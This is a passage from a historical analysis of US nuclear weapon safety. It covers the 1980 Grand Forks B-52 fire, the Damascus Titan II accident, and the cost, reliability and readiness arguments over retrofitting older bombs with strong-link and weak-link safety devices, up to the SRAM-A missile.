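Prairie Public reports that the B-52 carried eight nuclear missiles and four hydrogen bombs, and The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe* identifies them as eight SRAMs and four B28s. Some retellings wrongly describe all twelve weapons as missiles. Stevens doesn't name the base, but he refers to a "significant incident" at about this time involving two air-delivered weapon systems, which fits a mixed load. Fowler had named both types in his letter nearly six years earlier.

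The wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. Chernobyl released radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so he was most likely thinking of scattered plutonium. He may have been overstating the area at risk. The House panel estimated about 100 square kilometres for each exploded weapon, or about 1,200 for twelve, whereas Soviet authorities evacuated everyone within 30 kilometres of Chernobyl, an area of more than 2,800 square kilometres. ENDS would not have kept the plutonium in place, so Batzel's warning is a better argument for insensitive high explosive, or for parking bombers without weapons, than for the strong links and weak links that Sandia wanted most.

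The Grand Forks fire is evidence about how often weapons come close to burning. It doesn't add to the count of weapons that burned without detonating, because these weapons didn't burn. The risk of an accidental detonation is the chance of a severe accident multiplied by the chance that such an accident causes a detonation. People who pointed to the end of the airborne alert in 1968 were right that severe accidents had become less likely. But loaded bombers still stood at the ends of runways until 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Grand Forks fire showed that a badly assembled fuel part could still start a fire that lasted for hours within a few metres of twelve weapons.

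Three days later, on the evening of 18 September, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It rolled off the work platform, fell about seventy feet, bounced and hit the missile, and a pressurised fuel tank began to leak. Eight and a half hours later, the vapour exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured others and threw the warhead out of the silo. Searchers recovered it intact, with no release of radioactive material. Robert Peurifoy went to the site as Sandia's representative because Stevens had proposed a change that summer to have a senior weapon designer attend such accidents.

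The warhead at Damascus was not one of Fowler's air-delivered weapons, but it came through an explosion without detonating, which is slightly reassuring. Counting it as a twenty-fourth clean exposure, although this was a blast and the other 23 were fires, lowers the ceiling on the risk only from 12.2 per cent to 11.7. The accident does support the engineers' refusal to list every way in which things might go wrong, because a list drawn up in advance would probably not have included a dropped socket that bounced.

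The two accidents did make officials more willing to listen. On 29 October Charles Burks, who had drafted Fowler's letter, cited both in a talk to James Wade about improving the stockpile. Wade had succeeded Cotter as chairman of the Military Liaison Committee in 1978. The Department of Energy also asked the laboratories for material its staff could use to reassure the public. Sandia produced briefing slides and six supporting documents, including answers to 117 possible questions. Los Alamos and Livermore preferred something much shorter and vaguer, and hardly anyone used Sandia's version.

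### Harold Smith's objection

The most direct technical challenge to the engineers came from Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force. Lieutenant General Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general, had heard Sandia's case in June 1980 and again from Peurifoy in January 1981. He asked Smith, who was then on the staff of the Scientific Advisory Board, whether the basic finding was valid. Smith answered in a two-page letter on whether a B28 could detonate in a B-52 fuel fire, which was very nearly the situation at Grand Forks.

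Smith thought the behaviour of a burning weapon was highly predictable. He argued that there would be short circuits throughout the weapon, many of them to ground, meaning its metal structure. Current would take these paths rather than the longer one through the arming and firing parts. With dozens of such short circuits, no useful power would reach those parts and the weapon would not work, so a fire would only make a bomb less reliable.

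Stevens calls this "incredibly naive" but offers little counter-argument. Smith deserved a better reply, since he was a regular consultant to Livermore and later served on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which succeeded the Military Liaison Committee. Sandia did have an answer in the damaged W72 board on the table in Building 892. A heavy current in the ground circuit, where Smith expected current to flow harmlessly, had damaged the board and created new connections between other circuits. Spray later recalled that designers had always assumed a short to ground was safe, and that his tests had shown otherwise.

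Smith may still have been right about the great majority of fires. His picture is fairly close to Sandia's own principle of inoperability, but the designers of an ENDS weapon choose the part that fails and make sure it fails first. In a B28, the order of failures depended on the fire. Smith assumed that the harmless failures would come early enough, and a two-page letter could hardly show that this would be true in all but one in a million fires.

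Smith seems to have had some doubts himself. Schlosser reports that the Air Force's study, apparently Smith's, rejected the claim of unpredictability but urged the service to "expedite the proposed retrofit" of the Mark 28, another name for the B28. Until then, it recommended "extraordinary steps" to prevent and contain fires near the unmodified bombs. Smith therefore seems to have more or less agreed with Peurifoy about what to do with the B28.

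According to Schlosser, the Air Force followed neither recommendation. This seems too harsh about fire safety, because Stevens credits Leaf with better firefighting at Strategic Air Command's bases and a change in how alert crews started their B-52 engines. But the bombs went back on alert without strong links or weak links.

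## Were the objections about cost, reliability and readiness sound?

Harold Smith disputed what a burning bomb would do, but most of the other objections did not depend on that question. An official could accept all of Sandia's claims about charred circuit boards and still think that a retrofit cost too much or would make the weapons less reliable in war.

The engineers accepted that safety had to compete with other needs. Stevens reproduces a chart from Peurifoy's briefings that lists safety alongside reaction time, survivability, maintenance and other things planners must balance. He also holds that a weapon that meets the agreed safety limit should get no credit for being safer still, and that the choice should then depend on cost, size and weight. On this view, Sandia wanted the old weapons to meet the limit that applied to new ones, rather than to be as safe as possible at any cost.

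### What a retrofit would cost

The Defense Nuclear Agency, which helped to manage the stockpile for the Pentagon, warned that retrofits would be expensive and "in all probability will reduce funds available for future weapons". Schlosser, who quotes the warning, also gives two estimates of the price. Peurifoy thought a retrofit would cost about $100,000 per weapon. The White House budget office put the bill for the two most widely used Air Force bombs at $360 million. Together the figures imply about 3,600 bombs:

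- $360,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 3,600

The $360 million was small compared with what the Air Force was spending on its bombers. It was at most 3.6 per cent of the $10 billion or more that the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles. But the civilian agency, which had a smaller budget, paid for nuclear weapons. Peurifoy later put its average weapons budget between 1948 and 1989 at about $5.1 billion a year in 2010 dollars. If the $360 million is in 1974 dollars, it equals about $1.6 billion in 2010 dollars, or nearly a third of one year's budget. Spread over the ten years Fowler had proposed, the two bombs would have taken about 3 per cent of the budget each year.

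Fowler's letter listed seven types for retrofit or retirement. Retrofitting all seven, at the average cost of the two bombs the budget office had priced, would have taken about 11 per cent of the weapons budget for a decade. That estimate is probably too high, because those two bombs were the most numerous. Even so, the Defense Nuclear Agency was right that the designers of new weapons would notice the loss.

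### When would it pay for itself?

A retrofit is a kind of insurance, so its price has to be compared with the accident it might prevent. In 2022 dollars, $360 million from 1974 is about $2.2 billion. Nobody has had to clean up after an accidental nuclear explosion, but the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima suggest a cost of perhaps $75 billion to $125 billion. The retrofit breaks even when the chance of an explosion that it removes, multiplied by the cost of the explosion, equals its own price:

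- $2.2 billion ÷ $125 billion = 1.8 per cent
- $2.2 billion ÷ $75 billion = 2.9 per cent

The retrofit is therefore worth its price if it removes roughly a 2 to 3 per cent chance of an explosion over the weapons' remaining life. If the budget office made its estimate in the late 1970s, adjusting for inflation lowers the price to about $1.5 billion, and the retrofit would need to remove only a 1 to 2 per cent chance.

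The calculation leaves out deaths and the risk that a government would mistake the explosion for an attack and go to war. Including either would lower the break-even point, probably by a lot. A reactor is also a poor stand-in for a hydrogen bomb, which would destroy nearby buildings as well as contaminate the land.

Whether the old bombs really carried a 2 or 3 per cent risk depends on the number nobody had, the chance that a burning or crashed weapon would detonate. Suppose that five of the bombs would be in a severe accident before they retired, and that the retrofit would remove practically all of the risk:

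| Chance of a detonation per weapon in an accident | Chance over five weapons | Expected clean-up cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 5 per cent | $3.7 billion to $6.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.5 per cent | $370 million to $620 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 per cent | less than $1 million |

On clean-up costs alone, the $2.2 billion is well spent in the first row and wasted in the other two. Someone who could show that the old bombs already met Walske's limit would therefore have been right to call the retrofit a waste. But officials could not tell which row applied from the 23 weapons that had been through fires without detonating.

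The military doesn't seem to have made this calculation. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who led a review of nuclear weapon safety management in 1988, said later that he couldn't imagine the operational commands doing so unless the Secretary of Defense ordered it. Stevens reports that Colonel Marvin Sullivan of the Defense Nuclear Agency did try something similar for transport flights in 1974, weighing the economic, health and political consequences of flying weapons that contained plutonium. He recommended putting more weapons on each aircraft, which would mean fewer flights and save about $18 million a year.

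Specialists from the weapons laboratories objected that a crash would scatter more plutonium if each flight carried a larger load. If the Air Force halved the number of flights and doubled the load, it would halve the chance of a crash but double the plutonium aboard. The expected amount scattered would stay the same, but the worst accident would be worse. The chairman of the Military Liaison Committee reportedly shelved the proposal.

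### The case that safety upgrades are a bad buy

The best-developed version of the cost objection came years after the dispute ended, from Greg Mello, a critic of the weapons laboratories who belonged to the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico. In *No Design Changes Are Warranted* (1995), he argued that the country should aim for the optimal level of weapon safety rather than the maximum, because the same money could save many more lives elsewhere.

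He took his main example from Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel, who had imagined a very bad accident at the Trident submarine base upwind of Seattle. In their scenario, the high explosive in ten warheads goes off, and the plutonium eventually causes about 1,000 deaths from cancer. For the sake of argument, they gave this accident one chance in a thousand each year, or one expected death a year. Fitting about 3,000 submarine warheads with insensitive high explosive would cost about $1 billion, or $100 million for each death avoided over ten years. By comparison, various highway improvements saved a life for $30,000 to $300,000. The Navy then began loading missiles and warheads separately, which made the accident less likely and so raised the cost of each death avoided by the upgrade.

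The arithmetic is sound if one accepts the assumptions, but it concerns a later stockpile, the weapons that the United States planned to keep under the START II treaty of 1993. By Mello's account, these were already fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, and the few older weapons without ENDS were due to be retired. The upgrades he opposed were insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits, whose metal shell is meant to hold molten plutonium through a fuel fire. Both require designers to change the nuclear explosive itself, whereas he called changes to the electrical system "relatively routine". Peurifoy agreed with him about the nuclear parts, writing with Sidney Drell in 1994 that the country should not change them if it could no longer test them.

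Mello's method is still a fair test of the retrofits that Sandia wanted in the 1970s. Suppose an accidental explosion would kill 100,000 people and the retrofit lowers the chance of one by half a percentage point, as in the middle row of the table. The retrofit then saves 500 lives on average, at $4.4 million each, which is less than a twentieth of the price Mello objected to, even before allowing for inflation. That is still much more than it costs to save a life on the roads, but the Pentagon wasn't proposing to spend the money on road safety. The Defense Nuclear Agency wanted to protect the budget for new weapons, so the retrofits only had to be a better use of money than those weapons, which is an easier test.

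### Would the weapons still work?

Officers had good reason to distrust safety devices. In the 1960s the safety mechanism in Livermore's W47 warhead, which the Navy carried on its Polaris submarines, turned out to be badly faulty. Schlosser reports "almost zero confidence that the warhead would work as intended". Livermore tried for four years to repair the mechanism and failed, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads. The batteries in early permissive action links also tended to run down without warning, which left crews unable to unlock their weapons.

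A strong link could cause the same sort of trouble, because a weapon whose strong link sticks in the safe position is a dud. But the designers had some room for this. In the early 1950s, according to Stevens, a joint military and civilian committee decided that one failure in 100 uses was acceptable for a nuclear weapon. The earlier goal had been one in 50,000. Suppose that each of a weapon's two strong links fails to close once in 1,000 uses:

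- 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 2/1,000

Out of 1,000 weapons that only just met the reliability goal, ten would fail without the strong links and twelve with them, a difference too small for any war plan to have depended on.

The W47 was a more serious failure because a single defect disabled a whole class of warheads. A badly designed strong link could in principle do the same. But engineers can operate these switches repeatedly on a bench and test samples from the stockpile, whereas they can't fully test a change to the nuclear explosive without detonating one.

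The reliability objection is much stronger against insensitive explosive than against ENDS. Kidder (1991) estimated in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* that Livermore and Los Alamos would need 10 to 20 nuclear tests to develop insensitive-explosive replacements for the Minuteman and Trident warheads. John Immele of Los Alamos told a public hearing in 1994 that if insensitive explosive cracks, it sometimes fails to ignite on the far side of the crack.

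The Pentagon was also willing to rebuild old weapons to keep them reliable. Mello cites the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon submarine missile, whose high explosive deteriorated and gave off a reactive substance that could damage other parts. This made the warhead less likely to work but no more likely to explode by accident, and the United States rebuilt every W68 in the stockpile. Having accepted that much disruption for reliability, officials had little basis for calling it impractical to retrofit a few thousand bombs for safety.

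### Would safety slow the bombers down?

The military had resisted the permissive action link in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", as Schlosser quotes them. Jack Howard of Sandia remembered that after he demonstrated a prototype, officers told him he had an interesting solution but they had no problem for it to solve. The lock did not protect weapons in fires and crashes, but officers could raise the same objection about readiness to any device that has to operate before a weapon can be used on the President's order, since it may take time or fail to open.

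*Nuclear Weapon Safety*, a classified study that Sandia Corporation produced with Los Alamos and Livermore in October 1961, contains a good reply to the objection about readiness. It conceded that safety was fairly easy to gain by giving up readiness, but added that more safety "may make a higher degree of readiness tenable". A government can leave bombs on aircraft beside a runway if it trusts them to be safe in a crash; otherwise it may have to lock them away. The United States lost readiness in roughly this way when it ended the airborne alert after the Thule crash. The unsigned Pentagon paper of April 1975 took the same view of safety and readiness.

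The writers also cautioned that a system of remotely operated locks might give an enemy a way to disable a large part of the arsenal.

Some safety measures did make weapons slower to use. Stevens says the Navy long insisted that each of its weapons have a removable part, which the local commander would keep until the weapon was needed. Putting the part back took time, and the delay became intolerable for submarine missiles. ENDS requires no such part, so a bomb can stay loaded and ready, although the crew has to send the unique signal and a retrofitted bomb needs an aircraft equipped to send it.

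The retrofit itself would have taken bombs out of service, though not many at a time. Modifying 3,600 bombs over ten years means modifying 30 a month. If each were away for a month, the Air Force would be without 30 bombs at any time, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Taking unmodified weapons off alert was a much bigger demand. A bomber that has to be loaded after a warning can't take off within minutes, and an attack may destroy it on the ground. This was a serious objection in the mid-1970s, and Fowler had allowed for it by exempting missions that national security absolutely required. The Air Force could also have put safer weapons on those missions as the new bombs arrived. Blair (2014), reviewing Schlosser's book, concludes that "the perceived need for nuclear weapons to be readily usable" overrode concern for their safety. That seems right about the alert, but it doesn't explain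 the resistance to retrofits, which would have reduced readiness very little.

### Were procedures and fire-fighting enough?

By the late 1980s, Moe recalled, the Air Force's best argument was that it had improved its procedures and fire control since Grand Forks, so another fire was very unlikely. The accident record partly supports this. The military counted 31 serious nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968 but only one over the next 22 years, at Damascus, a drop too large to be due to chance.

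Most of the credit probably belongs to the end of the airborne alert. Kidder found that 84 per cent of the accidents had involved aircraft. Minuteman missiles had had one serious accident in 28 years, when a small rocket fired by mistake and a warhead fell 75 feet without exploding, and the Navy's submarine missiles had had none. He concluded that in peacetime the military should stop flying nuclear weapons, stop keeping them on aircraft near working runways, and keep them away from any aircraft that was refuelling or starting its engines. He preferred these rules to an expensive programme of fire-resistant pits.

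The civilian agency had already made a change of this kind. Between 1973 and 1977 a study group that included Stevens worked out the risk of moving weapons by road, rail and air. It collected national accident rates, estimated how severe an accident each weapon could withstand, and calculated how much each precaution would reduce the risk. The group found that crashes on take-off and landing were the main danger. The agency stopped its air shipments, added insulation to its rail cars and bought special trailers for road transport, none of which required opening up a weapon.

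Procedures can greatly improve safety, and can do so faster than a retrofit. However, the procedures with the best record work by keeping weapons away from aircraft. The Air Force was offering better fire-fighting and safer engine starts with the weapons still aboard, even though the bombs had survived the Grand Forks fire because of the wind.

Procedures also depend on people. The 1961 Sandia Corporation study called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. Stevens saw an example as a young Army officer in the early 1950s. During a training exercise with a dummy weapon, a technician noticed a reading that meant battery power had reached the circuits too soon. He pulled out the arming plug to make the weapon safe, which fired the detonators. With real explosive, the blast would have killed everyone in the building. Schlosser reports that about 114,000 people were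 cleared to work with nuclear weapons in 1980, and that some 1,700 of them lost their clearance that year because of drugs.

Better procedures could not meet Walske's limit, which applied to each accident, because they make accidents rarer but do not make a bomb safer once it is in a fire. They do weaken the financial case for a retrofit. If the Air Force made severe accidents ten times rarer, the retrofit would prevent a tenth as much damage for the same money. An official who cared only about the total risk could reasonably have chosen effective procedures first.

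### Would new weapons soon replace the old ones?

Sandia's own managers had used the replacement argument in February 1974, and the Air Force was still using it in the late 1980s, when it told Moe that the few unmodified weapons would leave the inventory within months. The argument is good if the weapons really are about to be retired, because modifying them would then bring little benefit.

Kidder graded the safety of every American weapon in July 1991, which makes it possible to see how the prediction turned out. He gave a D to weapons with none of the modern features and a C-minus to those with incomplete electrical protection. Most of the types in Fowler's letter of 1974 were still on his list, though he marked all of these as already retired or on the way out:

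| Weapon | Kidder's grade | Replacement he names |
|---|---|---|
| B43 bomb | D | None |
| B57 bomb | D | None |
| B61-0 bomb | D | B61-6 and B61-9 |
| B61-2 bomb | D | B61-8 |
| W69, on the SRAM-A missile | D | SRAM II |
| B28 bomb, in a version from 1983 | C-minus | None |
| B53 bomb, in a version from 1988 | C-minus | None |

Some replacements had come on time. The B61-3 and B61-4, which Fowler wanted in place of the B43, entered the stockpile in about 1980, but the B43 stayed in service alongside them for years. Others never entered the stockpile. The B77, which was supposed to replace the B28FI, proved too expensive. SRAM II was still in development when Kidder wrote, and President George H. W. Bush cancelled it two months later.

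The break-even risk depends heavily on when the old weapons are expected to be replaced. A $2.2 billion retrofit pays for itself at a risk of about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent a year if they are expected to last five more years, but at only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent if they are expected to last fifteen. Fifteen and a half years passed between Fowler's letter and the removal of SRAM-A from alert. An official who assumed every year that the old weapons had only five years left would have rejected the retrofit every time, and each decision would have looked sensible when he made it.

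By the late 1980s the Air Force was right that retrofitting the last few weapons made little sense. But Fowler had also asked for the unmodified weapons to be taken off alert in the meantime. If they were leaving service within months, the Air Force would have lost only a few months of their readiness by agreeing.

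## Why did new weapons get the safety features while old ones waited?

The new bombs that reached the Air Force in these years carried ENDS, and officers raised little objection to it. New weapons got the safety features before old ones mostly because of how the government acquired weapons. Sandia had to design an electrical system for each new weapon anyway, so it could include strong links and weak links from the start. It could only ask for changes to weapons already in service.

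### Peurifoy's signature

After becoming director of weapon development in 1973, Robert Peurifoy required ENDS in every new design. He could enforce this because no new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile until Sandia signed a major assembly release. Schlosser reports that Peurifoy refused to sign for any new weapon without the safety devices. A refusal would have delayed a weapon that one of the armed services was waiting for, so the threat was probably enough. He had no such leverage over old bombs, because their releases had been signed years before and nobody had to sign again to keep them on alert.

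The first weapon with ENDS was a version of the B61, a fairly light bomb that fighters and bombers carry. Peurifoy later dated its arrival to 1976. But the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), their annual safety report to the President for 1988, that the B61-5 was the first weapon to meet Walske's criteria fully and entered the stockpile in 1977. The House panel also gives 1977, so Peurifoy was probably off by a year. By his account, other versions of the B61 combined ENDS with insensitive high explosive in 1979, and a missile warhead did so in 1981.

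This route was dependable but slow. Insensitive explosive, which entered the stockpile only through new and rebuilt weapons, was in 21 per cent of weapons in 1987 and 24 per cent in 1988. The two departments planned to reach 59 per cent by 1998. At that rate, about 3.5 percentage points a year, the last weapon would have received it in about 2010. ENDS spread faster because designers also put it into some warheads without insensitive explosive.

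### The Air Force's three conditions

According to Peurifoy's notes, the Air Force supported the new safety devices as long as they required no changes to existing aircraft, no extra actions by crews and no Air Force money. New weapons easily met the funding condition because the civilian agency paid for them. The aircraft condition was harder to meet because older planes had no equipment to send the unique signal.

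The F-4 fighter was one of these. The Air Force wanted it to carry the B61-5, so it had Sandia add an external switch that could bypass one of the bomb's two safety devices. Fowler had warned about this kind of override in 1974. Under the proposed safety rules, crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb for alert and leave it there for the whole alert. The B61-5 was the first bomb designed with ENDS, and it would have spent the alert beside a runway, where it was most exposed to accidents. Stevens thought the bypass would cancel much of the safety improvement.

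When Sandia objected in December 1977, the Energy Department's weapons office took offence. It told the laboratory to send future comments through the department's Albuquerque office, which had already approved interim rules without consulting Sandia's staff. Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, sent a strongly worded protest. In his draft, he warned that the department might end up with safety rules no civilian had signed, which he called "unfortunate if not illegal". Stevens persuaded him to change "illegal" to "contrary to statutory intent".

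At Stevens's suggestion, a review team then visited an air base in West Germany and recommended approving the rules. Leon Smith, Sandia's voting member, wrote that crews could wait until their last opportunity before take-off to bypass the device and still leave on time. His suggestion was good because it would have kept the protection in place for nearly the whole alert, but it would also have added a task to the rush to take off, which the Air Force wanted to avoid. Sandia did not take the disagreement higher, partly because the F-4 was about to lose its nuclear mission.

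Other fighters had the same problem for much longer. In 1988 the two departments agreed that by 2000 every nuclear-capable American tactical aircraft would have equipment to send the unique signal. That deadline was 23 years after the B61-5 entered the stockpile.

Peurifoy found a quicker solution for the large bombers. Strategic Air Command had resisted permissive action links for almost twenty years. When it accepted them, its bombers needed new cockpit control boxes, which Sandia was to produce under a contract with the Energy Department. Peurifoy quietly arranged for the boxes to include a unique-signal generator along with the switch that unlocked the weapons. The Air Force had already agreed to install the boxes, so he didn't have to ask it for a separate change to the aircraft.

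Schlosser, who tells the story, calls this "a bit of devious behavior", but the generator could hardly have stayed secret for long, because someone had to maintain it. *CM-458/U Signal Comparator*, an unrestricted Sandia report by Merritt and Kestly from June 1980, describes a tester that checks whether an aircraft is sending the unique signal properly by measuring the voltage and the width and order of the pulses.

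### The B77 and Livermore's rival device

Some of the resistance to ENDS in new weapons came from the Livermore laboratory. In 1974 Livermore and Sandia's California branch were starting work on the B77, a strategic bomb that Fowler hoped would replace several old ones. It was the California team's first complete bomb programme. The team encountered ENDS in May 1974, about two years after it became the standard approach for new designs. By mid-1977 the cost of the B77 had alarmed people across the nuclear weapons programme. Livermore blamed ENDS and complained that Sandia was pricing new weapons "out of the market". The government cancelled the bomb that December.

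Stevens disputes Livermore's claim that ENDS helped cause the cancellation of the B77, the bomb that was supposed to replace the B28. He calls ENDS a "convenient scapegoat" and says that later reviews traced the cost to the many new technologies used throughout the design. He was defending his own department's work, but other evidence supports him. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, attributes the cancellation to the cost, complexity and weight of the delivery system. Crews had to be able to drop the B77 at supersonic speed from 60,000 feet or at high subsonic speed from as low as 100 feet. For the low drop, the designers used a gas generator to stop the bomb rolling and a special parachute to lift it until the main one opened. The government had also cancelled the B-1A, the bomber meant to carry the B77.

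Livermore reused many of the B77's parts in the B83, which entered service in 1983 with ENDS. If ENDS alone had made the B77 unaffordable, it should have made the B83 unaffordable too.

Livermore had meanwhile begun developing its own safety device. Its staff circulated reports for comment, and one reached a Sandia vice president in a blank envelope. The first version used an electronic logic circuit, which reviewers considered weak because a single event could bypass it. Livermore then tried a mechanical device that acted on the detonators. In 1977 and 1978, it developed this device from a simple lock into one that responded to a unique signal, which was Sandia's own principle.

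In early 1979 Livermore announced that it would use the device in the W84, the warhead of a new ground-launched cruise missile. Tom Cook, who still ran Sandia's California branch, agreed to carry it as a backup for one of the warhead's two strong links. In March 1980 Livermore made its device the first choice, and by late 1981 its project leader was proposing to replace the other strong link too. Stevens tells the story as a warning that no agreement between the agencies covers who designs the safety features. Peurifoy also had reason to worry, since his refusal to sign would have carried less weight if another laboratory had designed the safety devices.

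But Livermore had a reasonable case. Stevens lists "all-the-eggs-in-one-basket" among the arguments in the dispute, which presumably meant that a weapon should not depend entirely on one laboratory's approach. The one-in-a-million figure depends on the two strong links failing independently, and devices from different laboratories are less likely to share a hidden flaw. Replacing both links with Livermore's designs would have lost this advantage. The rivalry does not seem to have made the warhead less safe, since the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy later listed the W84 among the weapons that met the 1968 criteria and had insensitive explosive.

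### Brodie's plan for the old weapons

In the autumn of 1977, Richard Brodie drew on the joint safety study of 1975 and 1976 to plan which weapons already in service to retire, retrofit or replace, and when. He also checked that the laboratories and factories could do the work, a step Stevens particularly admired. Some of his proposals needed no new hardware. For the Genie air-defence rocket, he wanted rules against loading it in peacetime, and he wanted crews to train on retired warheads that no longer held nuclear material. He also wanted the very large B53 bomb taken off normal peacetime alert.

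Peurifoy put the B28FI at the top of his list. The B77 was due to replace it between 1982 and 1985, and he proposed a retrofit to make it safer until then. He circulated the draft on 30 November 1977. The government cancelled the B77 the following month, which left the B28FI with no replacement on the way.

Peurifoy wrote in his covering letter, which Sandia National Laboratories reprinted with the other papers on the plan, that the government would need "a substantial refurbishment effort" unless it decided to replace more of its old weapons. If it did replace more of them, he wrote, it could avoid spending resources on "less capable, existing weapons". He described the choice fairly, but he also gave the Pentagon a respectable reason to prefer replacement.

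The Energy Department's Albuquerque office turned the draft into a formal proposal, which reached the Defense Department in September 1978. The programme would take eleven years, during which the factories were expected to be busy with new weapons. The office therefore preferred kits that could be installed at military bases. Some B61s had to go back to Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, so the office suggested making their kits in advance and fitting them when delays to new weapons gave the plant spare time. It also noted that it hadn't yet included the programme's operating costs in its budget request.

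The office proposed modifying only some weapons, with priority for those that were both vulnerable and exposed. A missile that might respond badly to a stray electrical signal was a smaller worry underground in a remote part of the United States than above ground near a European city. For the same reason, the office thought the B28FIs on alert might be the only ones that needed a retrofit.

### The Pentagon's answer

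James Wade, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, replied on 20 March 1979. He supported the aim of a safer stockpile, but his first priority was to put modern safety features into new weapons. He would consider retrofits as long as they didn't interfere with production of those weapons. By Stevens's count, the department accepted the proposed retrofits for the B28FI and the B61, called for more study of ten other systems and excluded 17.

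The Pentagon refused less than the figure of 17 suggests. Two of the excluded warheads, the W76 and W78, were new and already had ENDS. Four more were on older ballistic missiles, which had a much better accident record than bombers. Wade excluded most of the others because he expected the services to replace or retire them, or because a study was under way. He excluded the W69, the SRAM-A warhead, pending an Air Force safety review and a study of another missile.

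Some of the expected replacements never came. Wade gave "replacement" as the reason for excluding the W33 and the W48, both nuclear artillery shells, but nine years later both were still in the stockpile. Congress had limited production of the shell meant to replace the W48, and the Departments of Defense and Energy expected to keep the W48 for the foreseeable future.

The systems that needed more study could also wait a long time. Wade recommended modifying the W31, the warhead of the Army's Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles, but not in the way the Energy Department had proposed. A joint study tried to settle the differences, and the Army staff responded in October 1980. By then Sandia had assigned its designers to other work, and in 1981 its president said he could not commit to a date. The Nike Hercules warhead was retired in 1988.

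Even the accepted retrofits were hard to fund. In April 1980 Morgan Sparks, then Sandia's president, told the House Armed Services Committee that "the requested funding was not included in the budget". Stevens had drafted the testimony, partly to vent his frustration at what he saw as a lack of national resolve. The Energy Department office that coordinated the proposal had at least three directors over the decade, so Sandia had to keep the programme going through each change of director.

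Stevens counts three hardware retrofit programmes, probably those for the B28FI, the W31 and the B61-1, which Sandia's president discussed in a 1981 progress letter. He adds that, over time, changes in deployment and early retirements achieved the aims for safety, security and control.

### The B28 retrofit

Sandia began developing the B28 kit in April 1979, a month after Wade's reply. According to the 1981 letter reprinted by Sandia National Laboratories, funding problems had delayed the work by a year, but the design was complete and the first kits were due to reach the Air Force in April 1983. Besides improving safety in accidents, the kit by then included a modern permissive action link and better protection against electromagnetic interference. These additions probably made the retrofit more attractive to the Air Force, but they must also have raised its cost.

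Kidder dates the modified B28 to 1983, but Schlosser says the retrofit programme began in 1984, then ran out of money and stopped a year later. Work must have resumed, because by the end of 1988 every B28 on alert had been modified. The Defense Department barred the unmodified bombs from alert and from exercises in which crews prepared bombers for war.

This was close to the Energy Department's proposal ten years earlier to modify only the bombs on alert. A bomb in a storage bunker is much less likely to be in a fuel fire than one on an aircraft. Keeping the unmodified bombs off alert also gave Fowler the restriction he had asked for in 1974, but only for this weapon.

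The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy acknowledged that the modified bombs still did not meet modern safety criteria. The plan Wade approved gave the B28 one new strong link, while a new bomb had two. Based on the House panel's figure of one in a thousand for a single link, the modified B28's risk could be a thousand times Walske's limit. It could still be much safer than before. If an unmodified B28 had a one-in-a-hundred chance of detonating in a severe accident, reducing that to one in a thousand would cut the risk by 90 per cent.

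### The B53 and the B61-1

The B53 also received one strong link, but its retrofit took about 20 months, while the B28's had taken about nine years from Wade's approval. The B53 had gone into inactive reserve in 1984, and in 1987 the Air Force wanted some of these bombs back on alert. The Energy Department began an accelerated retrofit programme that February and finished it by October 1988. The work may have been faster partly because it involved only a limited number of bombs. But the Air Force also needed the B53 for a mission, and in this case the retrofit helped it to put a weapon on alert.

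The B61-1, a strategic version of the B61, got the most thorough treatment. The factory rebuilt it as the B61-7, with modern electrical safety and insensitive explosive. Wade had timed the work to coincide with planned changes to the B-52 and FB-111 bombers, and had made it conditional on continued funding for those changes. This avoided putting a modern bomb on an aircraft that could not send the unique signal.

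The B61-7 also went through the approval process for a new weapon. Representatives of the Air Force, Navy and Army reviewed its design in July 1985, and the Defense Department accepted it as a standard stockpile weapon that November. By the end of 1988, it had replaced every B61-1 on alert. The rebuild added the full set of modern safety features by turning an old bomb into what was practically a new one.

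In March 1986, the Energy Department's director of military application wrote to Tom Cook, Sandia's executive vice president, to thank the lab for finishing the B61-7 on schedule. Twelve years earlier, Cook had been one of the two vice presidents who opposed retrofitting old weapons.

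## What finally took the last of these weapons off alert?

By the end of 1988, the Air Force had modified or replaced the old bombs on alert aboard its large bombers, but the SRAM-A, a 14-foot missile with a W69 warhead, remained. Stars and Stripes' *Bombers' missiles ordered removed* (1990) put the warhead's yield at 170,000 tons of TNT, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force had bought about 1,500 of the missiles in the early 1970s, and Schlosser reports that about a thousand were still on alert bombers.

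In their safety report for 1988, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy called the SRAM-A the only weapon on alert without an improved system to prevent accidental detonation. They expected to keep it on alert until about 1998, when the Air Force would have nearly all of its replacements, the SRAM II. Their concern about the old missile had led them to move the last SRAM II delivery from 1999 to 1998. In 1989, problems with the SRAM II and a cut in funding for fitting it to the B-1B bomber delayed the new missile's warhead by a year.

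The Secretary of Defense approved the safety rules for every weapon and could take the SRAM-A off alert whenever he chose, without waiting for its replacement. Sandia had trouble getting the matter to him.

### Unanswered letters

On 26 February 1988, Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programme, asking him to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council to Sandia for a briefing on the older weapons, but Wade did not reply. The Council had three members, two senior Pentagon officials and one from the Energy Department.

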